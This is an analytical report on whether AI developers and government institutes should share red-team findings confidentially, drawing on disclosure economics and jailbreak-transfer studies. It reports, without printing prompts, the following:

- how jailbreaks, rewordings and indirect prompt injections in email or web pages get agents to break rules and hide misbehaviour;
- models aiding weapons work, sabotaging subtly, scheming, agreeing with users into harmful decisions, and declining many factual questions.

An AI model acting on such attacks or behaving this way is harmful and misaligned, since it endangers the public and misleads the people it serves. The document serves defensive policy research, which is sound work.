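# Confidential Sharing of AI Red-Team Findings Among Developers and Government Institutes

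## What a red-team finding is and who could receive it

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. In AI, testers try to get a model to do things its developer wants to prevent, such as writing malicious software or explaining how to make a chemical weapon. The testers may be the developer's own staff or outsiders. A red-team finding is any weakness, harmful capability or working attack they discover, together with the data that shows it. Many findings are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should stop.

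Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block harmful requests or answers. It also analysed usage afterwards for patterns of misuse.

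Whoever holds a finding can publish it or share it through a closed channel, which sends findings only to named recipients who accept limits on use and onward sharing. The usual argument for closed channels is that some findings are information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm by spreading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives this reason for keeping some of its safety material from the public. But people outside the channel learn nothing from it, including academic defenders, the university and independent researchers who study attacks to build or test protections.

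One of the three main possible recipients is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange findings. It dates from July 2023, and its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office of the Commerce Department that tests commercial models for security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Documents about its work with developers mostly use the name CAISI.

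The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a research body within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

### What a finding contains

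Suppose a tester at Developer A discovers that framing a request in a certain way gets A's chatbot to help break into computer networks. The chatbot answers 40 of 50 harmful requests framed this way. The tester tries the same prompts on the public models of two rivals, B and C, which answer 30 and 20. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, answers 45.

The tester's report would contain a description of the weakness, the prompts, the models' harmful answers, the success rates and, once A has one, the fix. These parts differ in whom they help. The exact prompts are useful to both defenders and attackers. A defender needs them to reproduce the failure and train a classifier against it, while an attacker can paste them into the model. The harmful answers are worse to leak, because someone who has them no longer needs the jailbreak. A defender can use a few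 of them to train a filter and to show that the model gave real help rather than plausible nonsense.

Success rates mostly help defenders, provided they come with details. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Other developers can copy a fix, but attackers can learn from it too. In ordinary software, attackers sometimes work backwards from a security patch to find the vulnerability it fixes.

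Publishing a general description of the weakness is easier to defend than publishing any other part of a red-team finding. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and letting researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed delay.

Until 2026 the industry had no common way to express how much a given jailbreak helps an attacker. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different harmful tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The second score is low for a narrow jailbreak, which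 unlocks one specific behaviour, and high for a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours.

On the last count, a technique that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scale therefore rates a jailbreak as less severe simply because it is secret. That is reasonable only as long as nobody else finds the same technique, and there is reason to think others could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, combining simple techniques that were already public produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

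### Five routes for one finding

If Developer A keeps the finding in-house, only A can repair its model, and B and C remain exposed to anyone who discovers the same flaw. The risk that the finding itself is misused is as small as it can be, since that would take a leak, a theft or a rogue employee, but no outsider can check that the flaw was real or that A's repair works. Independent researchers sometimes end up confining their findings to one developer against their wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second affected company.

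A might instead tell one affected rival, B. Both firms can then repair their models, and B becomes the first party able to check A's claim, because it can run the prompts itself. C is no better off. B now has a working attack on C, and on A if A has not finished its own repair, as well as an embarrassing fact about a competitor. B may also do nothing with the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that a Grok model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

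If A shares a finding through an industry body, it doesn't have to guess who else has the problem. If A, B and C all belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), one message lets all three test and repair their models. More people at more companies then know about the attack, though all of them work for firms with something to lose from a leak. Vendors outside the FMF and the public are not told. The FMF says that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped their efforts to make their systems safer, but its update gives no figures that an outsider could test. An earlier review of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

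A government institute can test the finding, press the developer and warn other officials, but it cannot repair a model it does not own. Of the closed recipients, it is probably the best placed to check A's claim, because it has no product to sell and sometimes sees more than a rival would. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The possible misuse is different, since a state that conducts its own cyber operations has a use for working attacks. Whether the public sees the result depends on the institute. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, although NIST, its parent agency, was still inviting comments on the office's draft guidance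 for evaluators.

Governments can also react more forcefully than a rival would. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

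Publication, the last route, gives the finding to everyone at once. B, C and every other vendor can start on a repair, and academic defenders can check the claim and test whether A's fix also stops variants of the attack. But anyone who wants to break into a network can read it the same day, very likely before the slower vendors have acted.

### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

People in software security have worked on this problem for decades and use a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if several vendors have the same problem. The vendors write a patch during an agreed embargo, before the flaw is made public. They then release the patch, and an advisory tells users what was wrong and why they should update. The embargo has a time limit so that a vendor cannot suppress the report by delaying. *Coordinated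 Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), by a coordinator of vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, gives 90 days as the maximum for those projects and says the process is "bursting at the seams" from the current flood of reports.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered fixes between vendors since 1988. It has also handled jailbreaks, in a case very similar to the invented one. Two researchers reported techniques that worked with almost the same wording on the services of seven or eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that the center notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published on 25 April, and gave X, the company behind Grok,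 17 days' notice.

This produced little information by the standards of software disclosure. The advisory reports that various vendors had changed their services to block the techniques, but it doesn't show which vendors fixed what. It lists seven companies and includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The entries for the other six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, read "Unknown".

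### Where AI flaws differ from software flaws

Part of the difficulty is that several developers may have to act on the same finding. When a jailbreak works on several models, there is no common component to repair, so each developer has to retrain or filter its own model. Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in 2021, also affected a vast number of products, but it was in a single logging library, whose maintainers could write one patch for everyone else to install.

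Longpre and colleagues found that organisations which receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected developer separately. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Policies often excluded jailbreaks.

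A good software patch removes the vulnerability, while a safeguard against a jailbreak only makes it less likely to work, and usually makes the model somewhat less useful to honest users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and says software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. Its severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy.

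Developers and researchers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks using a handful of examples. This disagreement is especially important for closed channels. A 90-day embargo makes sense if a fix will be ready by day 90. Otherwise, the choice is between publishing an attack that still works and keeping it secret indefinitely, and the closed channel may become permanent. If a few examples are enough for a fix, sharing them quickly is very useful, and there is less reason to keep the finding secret afterwards.

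Open-weight models make the timing even harder. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or add a classifier to them. Old software also goes unpatched, but its users are the likely victims and have a reason to update, whereas someone running an old open-weight model may be the attacker. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the invented case, A, B and C could all finish their repairs, and publication would still give attackers a technique that works on the fourth model. It is less certain how much harm this would add, since someone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals out of the model without needing a jailbreak.

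### What the evidence has to settle

The case for closed channels depends on whether they improve defences. A firm's model must be harder to break after the firm receives a finding through the channel than it would have been with only the firm's own testers and the published research. Proof that firms exchange material would not be enough to show this.

Confidential sharing also excludes some people who could use the findings. A vendor that never hears of a flaw cannot repair it, and academic defenders cannot test a protection against an attack they have not seen. How much they lose depends on how much of the information they need is public anyway.

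A firm that joins a sharing channel is not obliged to share its most important findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as reasons firms hold back. Antitrust law also gives competitors reason to be careful about what they tell each other. If these fears are strong enough, firms will keep their most important findings in-house, however well the channel works.

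## Theory: when competing firms share security findings

Economists began to model firms' reluctance to share security findings in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), groups in which firms in the same industry tell each other about attacks and weaknesses. The models concern breaches and software flaws, but an AI developer with a red-team finding faces much the same problem, because sharing it would help a rival and have drawbacks for the developer. Laube and Böhme survey this literature in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and report that defenders often share less than would be best for society, because each decides in its own interest.

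### Free-riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each protect one set of data. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security so as to minimise that spending plus its expected loss from a breach. Every extra dollar lowers its probability of a breach by less than the dollar before. If one firm shares some fraction of what it learns, the same fraction of its spending also protects the other firm.

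Both firms gain if an outside body can force them to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar spent on findings that are shared protects the recipient as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose Developers A and B would each spend 10 alone, and each must share half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from the other, so both keep their old level of protection for a third less money.

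In this version nobody becomes safer, but in others security can rise or fall. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives help cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. A developer that received its rivals' jailbreaks might likewise shrink its own red team, leaving its model no harder to break than before.

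Without enforcement the arrangement collapses. If A stops sharing while B carries on, B loses A's help and goes back to spending 10. Half of that larger effort flows to A, which now needs to spend only 5. B can reason in the same way, and once both withhold, each is spending 10 again. Gordon and colleagues show that this holds more generally: a firm's costs rise as it shares more, so voluntary sharing falls to zero. (The proposition as printed has the inequality the wrong way round, but the terms in its proof multiply out to a rise.)

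Sharing has no direct cost in this model, and A withholds findings only to keep B working hard. The model also assumes that a firm's profits do not depend on whether its competitor suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that gained from a rival's breach would have a further reason to withhold. AI developers compete for the same customers, so the model probably understates their motive to withhold. It also leaves out customers' good opinion and the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, both of which could favour sharing.

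As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then treat a rival's losses from a breach as its own. The body would have to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its risk. This information is hard to get even for data breaches, and the harm from a jailbreak is even harder to quantify.

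### Customers and prices

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, get a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk of leaks that put off its own customers. Its sharing also raises demand for the rival's product, because customers have more confidence in a company that can learn from a competitor's experience.

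A firm can profit from helping a rival's sales because a rival with stronger demand raises its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. Relief from price competition is worth most when the products are close substitutes, so firms in more competitive industries share more. Larger firms also share more, and sharing by one firm encourages the other to share. Taken at face value, this suggests that the leading AI developers, which are large and sell similar products, should share a good deal.

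That conclusion depends heavily on how customers respond to sharing. If sharing lowered demand for the rival's product, neither firm would share anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that a firm gains more from a first small amount of sharing than it loses through leaks, which guarantees some sharing. In a closed channel, customers can see that a developer is a member but not what it contributes, so a developer could gain a reputation for sharing while contributing very little. The model doesn't cover this case because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that whatever firms share is truthful.

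A firm's incentive to share also depends on which of its rival's costs the information reduces. The incentive is weaker if the information makes it cheaper for the rival to serve each additional customer, because the rival can then cut its prices. A shared jailbreak mostly saves the rival the one-off work of finding it, so a firm would have more reason to share it than to share a finding that let the rival run a cheaper classifier on every conversation.

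Even in this more favourable model, firms share less when they decide separately than they would if they maximised their joint profits. Maximising joint profits would still produce less sharing than is best once customers' gains are counted. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour letting firms coordinate on security, provided they do not use the meetings to fix prices.

### Repeated exchange

Members of a sharing channel deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that withholds today may receive less tomorrow. The repeated donation game is the standard way to represent this, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes it as the most basic model of reciprocity. In each round, each of two players independently decides whether to incur a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Here c covers everything a firm loses by sharing a finding, including staff time,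 legal review and embarrassment, and b is what the finding is worth to the rival.

Suppose A and B each stop sharing permanently if the other withholds. While both share, each firm gains b from the other's findings and loses c by sharing its own, so it earns b − c per round. A firm that withholds gets b in that round and nothing afterwards. If a firm values each round at δ times the one before, with δ between 0 and 1, sharing forever is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding when δ ≥ c/b.

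With b = 10 and c = 4, sharing can last if δ is at least 0.4. If legal review and fear of lawsuits raise c to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. The weight δ reflects both the firm's patience and its confidence that the exchange will continue. A firm that sees a one-in-five chance of the channel closing before the next round has a δ of at most 0.8, so it would share if c were 4 but stop if c were 9. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how higher legal costs could end an exchange and how a safe harbour could revive it by lowering c.

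Firms also lose more by sharing some findings than others. Suppose δ is 0.5 and a firm loses 4 by sharing a typical finding. Continuing the exchange is then worth 6 to each firm today. That justifies sharing another typical finding, but not one that would lose the firm 9 because it exposes a serious failure. Firms could therefore share routine jailbreaks for years while withholding the findings that matter most.

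All this assumes that firms notice when a partner withholds findings. If B keeps quiet about a jailbreak that also works on A's model, A may never know. With b = 10 and c = 4, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.57 if A catches B only half the times it withholds and never accuses it wrongly.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, also allow for false accusations and any number of firms. They show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full sharing if an outside monitor publishes an assessment of each firm's honesty, even if the assessment is sometimes wrong. A group of more than two firms can also do this without a monitor if its members tell each other whom they suspect. Permanent expulsion would be too harsh, since an honest firm would eventually be expelled by mistake. In their two-firm example, a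 suspected firm instead expects to gain less from later rounds, and its partner expects to gain more. The proof gives no threshold for how patient the firms must be, and it assumes that monitoring is free.

*Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) proposes a mediator for firms that compete while relying on a common platform. Each firm decides how hard to look for flaws, then what to share. The mediator collects the flaws each firm has found and, without using payments, controls what it passes on so that firms need not fear losing their competitive advantage. An industry body could do this for AI developers, though it would first have to find out which jailbreaks work on which developers' models.

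### Leaks and the size of a channel

Every recipient of a finding could leak it. If, for illustration, each recipient leaks with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 11% with 6 recipients and 45% with 30. Leaks may not be independent, because a single break-in at a server that all recipients use could expose the findings regardless of the number of recipients. A growing channel might also admit less careful members, which would raise the 2%.

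Gal-Or and Ghose mention two alleged leaks, both involving the coordinator rather than an ordinary recipient. In January 2003 the security company NGSS claimed that the CERT Coordination Center had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, and broke off relations with the center. In the other case, a hacker reportedly intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. The calculation above leaves out the risk of a leak through the coordinator, which exists even in a very small channel.

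Leak risk alone does not keep a channel small, because new members also bring findings. Suppose a firm would lose 100 units if a finding it shared leaked, and a rival's finding is worth 10 units. The seventh recipient adds about 1.8 units to the expected loss from sharing each finding, and the thirty-first adds only about 1.1. Even in a large channel, existing members would welcome a newcomer whose findings were worth more than the expected loss it added.

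Overlap between firms' findings limits the size of a sharing group. In one version of Naghizadeh and Liu's model, each additional firm that shares adds less than the one before, because some of its information duplicates what others have shared. If a few developers with large red teams find most of the problems, the next applicant may add less than the 1.8 lost by admitting it, and an applicant that only receives findings adds nothing. The models therefore suggest that closed channels will stay small when a few firms hold most of the findings, and that their members will favour applicants who can contribute new ones.

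The case for a small channel is weaker if outsiders would soon find the same flaw anyway. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) that AI agents now let many people rediscover a vulnerability easily, so keeping it secret gains less time than it used to. If a leak did 20 units of harm instead of 100, the seventh recipient would add only about 0.35 units of expected harm.

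Landolt and colleagues model the related decision of when to release a new AI model that both software defenders and attackers can use. When both sides always got the latest model at the same time, moving from older to newer models raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders little better off. Giving the newest model to defenders first brought the frequency down to 0.26. These figures are rough because a panel of experts simulated by a language model estimated what each model can do. If the same logic applies to red-team findings, a sharing channel is useful mainly because it gives defenders inside it a head start that those outside do not get.

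### Why academics might be left out

Many university and independent researchers find flaws, and the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic pay suggest that outsiders' findings are worth buying. This weakens the exchange model's simple reason for excluding academic defenders, that they have nothing to trade. But paying a bounty doesn't carry the risk of a leak that comes with sharing one of the firm's own findings.

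Leak risk may therefore explain more of why academics are excluded. Admitting one careful university group would add little risk, but a rule that admitted academics in general could increase a channel's recipients from 6 to 30. Research groups also have students and visitors who come and go, although that does not prove that they leak more often than company staff.

The wish to publish is probably a bigger obstacle. A developer gains mostly by using a rival's finding to repair its own model, whereas an academic's career depends on papers. Suppose publishing a confidential finding would be worth 20 to an academic, on top of the 10 it is worth for research. In the repeated game with c = 4, the weight needed to keep the academic's promise credible rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The required weight would be lower if breaking the promise also damaged the academic's reputation. Academics also tend to publish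 their own findings, so a firm has little reason to trade for even a good finding that it can read in a few months without giving anything in return.

One could distinguish these explanations by looking at which academics get in. If academics were excluded only because they lacked findings to share, a researcher with a strong record of discovering jailbreaks would get in. If publication were the obstacle, a researcher who accepted a long embargo would have a better chance. If the concern were leaks, a few vetted groups could join, but not academics as a class.

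A channel's members may have sound reasons to exclude academics, but doing so can still leave everyone else worse off, because members have no reason to consider how outsiders would benefit from the defences academics would have built. The economic models largely leave out this benefit too. Gordon and colleagues exclude effects on firms outside the sharing group from their measure of social cost, and Gal-Or and Ghose count only two firms and their customers.

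Academics could also monitor whether members share their findings fully, without trading findings themselves. Naghizadeh and Liu name a research group as one possible outside monitor, alongside a government or an independent hacker. The group would publish ratings of how fully members share, which need not reveal any attack. It would probably need to see some confidential findings to rate members well, so they would still have to trust it not to leak them.

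## Experiments: whether one developer's findings help protect another's model

A jailbreak that Developer A shares with Developer B can make B's model safer only if the attack also works on that model and B can build a defence from what it receives. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly outside any sharing channel.

### Whether attacks carry over

Most of the evidence on whether findings carry over from one model to another comes from two public competitions. Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, ran the first in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break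 the rules of 44 invented deployments. In one deployment, the agent was a medical clerk told never to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly in every deployment.

The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had succeeded against more robust models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks needed almost no adaptation. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45% to 58% of deployments on three Gemini models from Google, and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

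Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attempt per deployment caused violations in 20% to 60% of deployments, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. These figures overstate how well attacks transfer between models, because the selection included attacks that people had developed on many of the same models. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are a cleaner test because neither was in the competition.

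A follow-up competition gives more exact rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and in most scenarios the agent also had to conceal its misbehaviour from the user. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

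| Model on which the attacks first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL (open-weight) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

How much a finding helps a rival therefore depends heavily on where it came from. Of all the attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, and some of those had been found on Opus itself. Attacks first found on a Claude or GPT model worked again in at least half of the reruns on that same model. If that holds for Opus, attacks from the other models worked on it at most about 1.7% of the time.

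These rates are rough. The set included only 44 attacks on Opus, so a measured rate of 44% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%. The organisers ran each attack only once per model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made carry-over look more common than it is. At the organisers' request, vendors switched off the filters that normally surround their models, so the results reflect the models' training and not the products customers use.

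Still, a difference this large would make reciprocal sharing harder to sustain. In the earlier example, a firm lost 4 by sharing a finding and gained 10 from a rival's. Suppose it gains the 10 only if the attack works on its own model. A finding with a 2% chance of working is then worth 0.2 on average, far less than 4, so the firm with the most robust model would lose by trading however patient it was. Its rivals would receive findings worth between 4.4 and 8.1 on average. The strongest firm might still trade if the few attacks that beat its model were worth far more than 10 to it, which is plausible because its own testers had missed them.

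The organisers' rules for sharing the attacks made little use of the fact that attacks on one developer's model can also work on another's. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. Under these rules, OpenAI would not get the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, even though those were the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they worked on no closed model. Academics working on defences can ask the organisers to run the full set for them, but they cannot study the strongest attacks.

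*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) helps explain why some attacks carry over. Attacks made through the input, such as the wording of a prompt, can work on many models because they all read the same text. Attacks that manipulate a model's internal representations tend to fail on other models, because each model has its own representations. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt on a freely downloadable model and paste it into a closed one, without access to any channel for sharing findings.

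More recent models also differ widely in how well they resist attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers in August 2026 found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Searches guided by an expert found about ten times as many as random searches. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove a model safe, as Amazon's researchers showed in June when they got round Fable 5's safeguards.

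A sharing channel would give the developers of the weaker models attacks that work on their models, but these developers may not gain the most from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that public techniques were enough to break two of four leading models, which suggests that the developers of those two already had access to many useful findings. If they have not acted on published attacks, confidential ones may not help them much.

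### Building a defence from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on whether a recipient can use a finding. Because attackers often break new defences within hours, the paper proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after seeing it. To test this, Peng and colleagues took six known kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one or more successful examples of each.

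The defender asks a language model to summarise how an example jailbreak works and to write imitations that request other harmful things. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 imitations for each kind of jailbreak. The defender then trains a filter on the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts, and the filter checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Finally, the defender adjusts the filter's sensitivity so that it blocks roughly as many harmless requests as before.

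With one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6%, averaged over GPT-4o and two open-weight models. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar variants, which changed or added some element of the attack, by 93.6%. A filter trained only on the original examples let through 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with about 1.3% for a filter trained on the full set of imitations.

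Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. This result looks a little better than it should because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, and the filter had partly adapted to it.

Members of a sharing channel would not need to exchange large collections of prompts, because one working prompt for each kind of attack could provide most of the protection. But a working prompt is also what an attacker wants. Peng and colleagues did not test whether a language model could write equally useful imitations from a description of the attack alone. If it could, developers could publish descriptions and keep the prompts private with little loss of protection.

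The experiment simulates a developer that catches attacks on its own system, not one that receives them from a rival. An example from another developer should still help if both systems face the same kind of attack, because the filter is separate from the chatbot and reads only the prompt. But all six kinds of attack were already public, and real attackers may change their methods once they know how the filter learns. Peng and colleagues also warn that a quick response is not enough where one harmful answer can do great damage, because the developer can respond only after somebody has seen the attack.

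Later studies support the central idea that defences need fresh examples. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with safe answers. Examples of older attacks did not protect against a new one, but adding a few examples of the new attack reduced its success. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that filters trained only once performed poorly against newer jailbreaks, while filters that kept learning could keep up with them.

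However, a developer can get fresh examples without relying on a rival. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough that a filter could keep learning from its own judgements of new prompts. A second method looked for text that made a model answer requests already known to be harmful. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than ordinary trained filters did, but it caught some new kinds that the continuously trained filter had missed. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a filter with an automated attacker that keeps generating new jailbreaks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine sets of tests, more than any filter it was compared with.

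Developers with many users or strong automated attack tools may therefore find much of what they need alone. Shared findings would be more useful to smaller vendors, which see fewer attacks, and for catching the rare attacks that automated methods miss. The average detection rate of 95% still misses one unsafe prompt in twenty, and a determined attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

There is also one well-documented case outside the laboratory. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier it trained after Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5 works about as well against the reported technique as the 2024 filter did against familiar attacks. The case shows that a developer can use an outsider's finding about its own model, but not that a finding about one company's model can protect another's.

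### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. They tested only models that were already public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust law may be the reason. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe how the models themselves behaved, not how well the full products would have stopped misuse.

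OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. OpenAI's human red-teamers had earlier found series of prompts that led particular models to disobey their instructions. To test directly whether these attacks carried over, the company replayed them word for word on Claude. Both Claude models resisted them better than o3, OpenAI's strongest model in that test. OpenAI notes that the comparison is not fair, because its testers had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models and might have found different ones in Claude.

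To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had marked some polite redirections as harmful answers. A company that sends a rival only a success rate could pass on the same kind of mistake, so including some of the answers is useful.

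At least one weakness appeared in both companies' models. Of the attacks tried, both Claude models were most vulnerable to a simple rewording of harmful requests, which also regularly worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It sometimes worked on o4-mini, while o3 was more resistant. A finding about any of these models would have been relevant to the other company.

OpenAI also tested for factual errors and for scheming, meaning deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a hidden goal. Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions in some tests, whereas o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall on the scheming tests.

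Anthropic's tests relied more on long simulated conversations in high-stakes situations. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that, in these tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 and found that models from both companies agreed with users too readily, sometimes endorsing harmful decisions. Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage.

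OpenAI says the exercise confirmed its existing research priorities and showed that models that reason before answering were generally safer. It also valued Anthropic's tests in areas it had explored less, such as whistleblowing. It reports that GPT-5 was better at resisting misuse and credits this partly to its own new training method. GPT-5 came out in early August, before the companies published their results, and OpenAI does not credit Anthropic's findings with any specific fix.

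Anthropic received evidence of how often its models declined factual questions and of the rewording that got past their training. It argued that companies should share what they learn from testing because no single team could think of every useful test. This is a reasonable case for exchanging test methods, but neither company measured whether the exchange made its next model safer. Both published their results, so the exercise also provides little evidence about whether findings should stay confidential.

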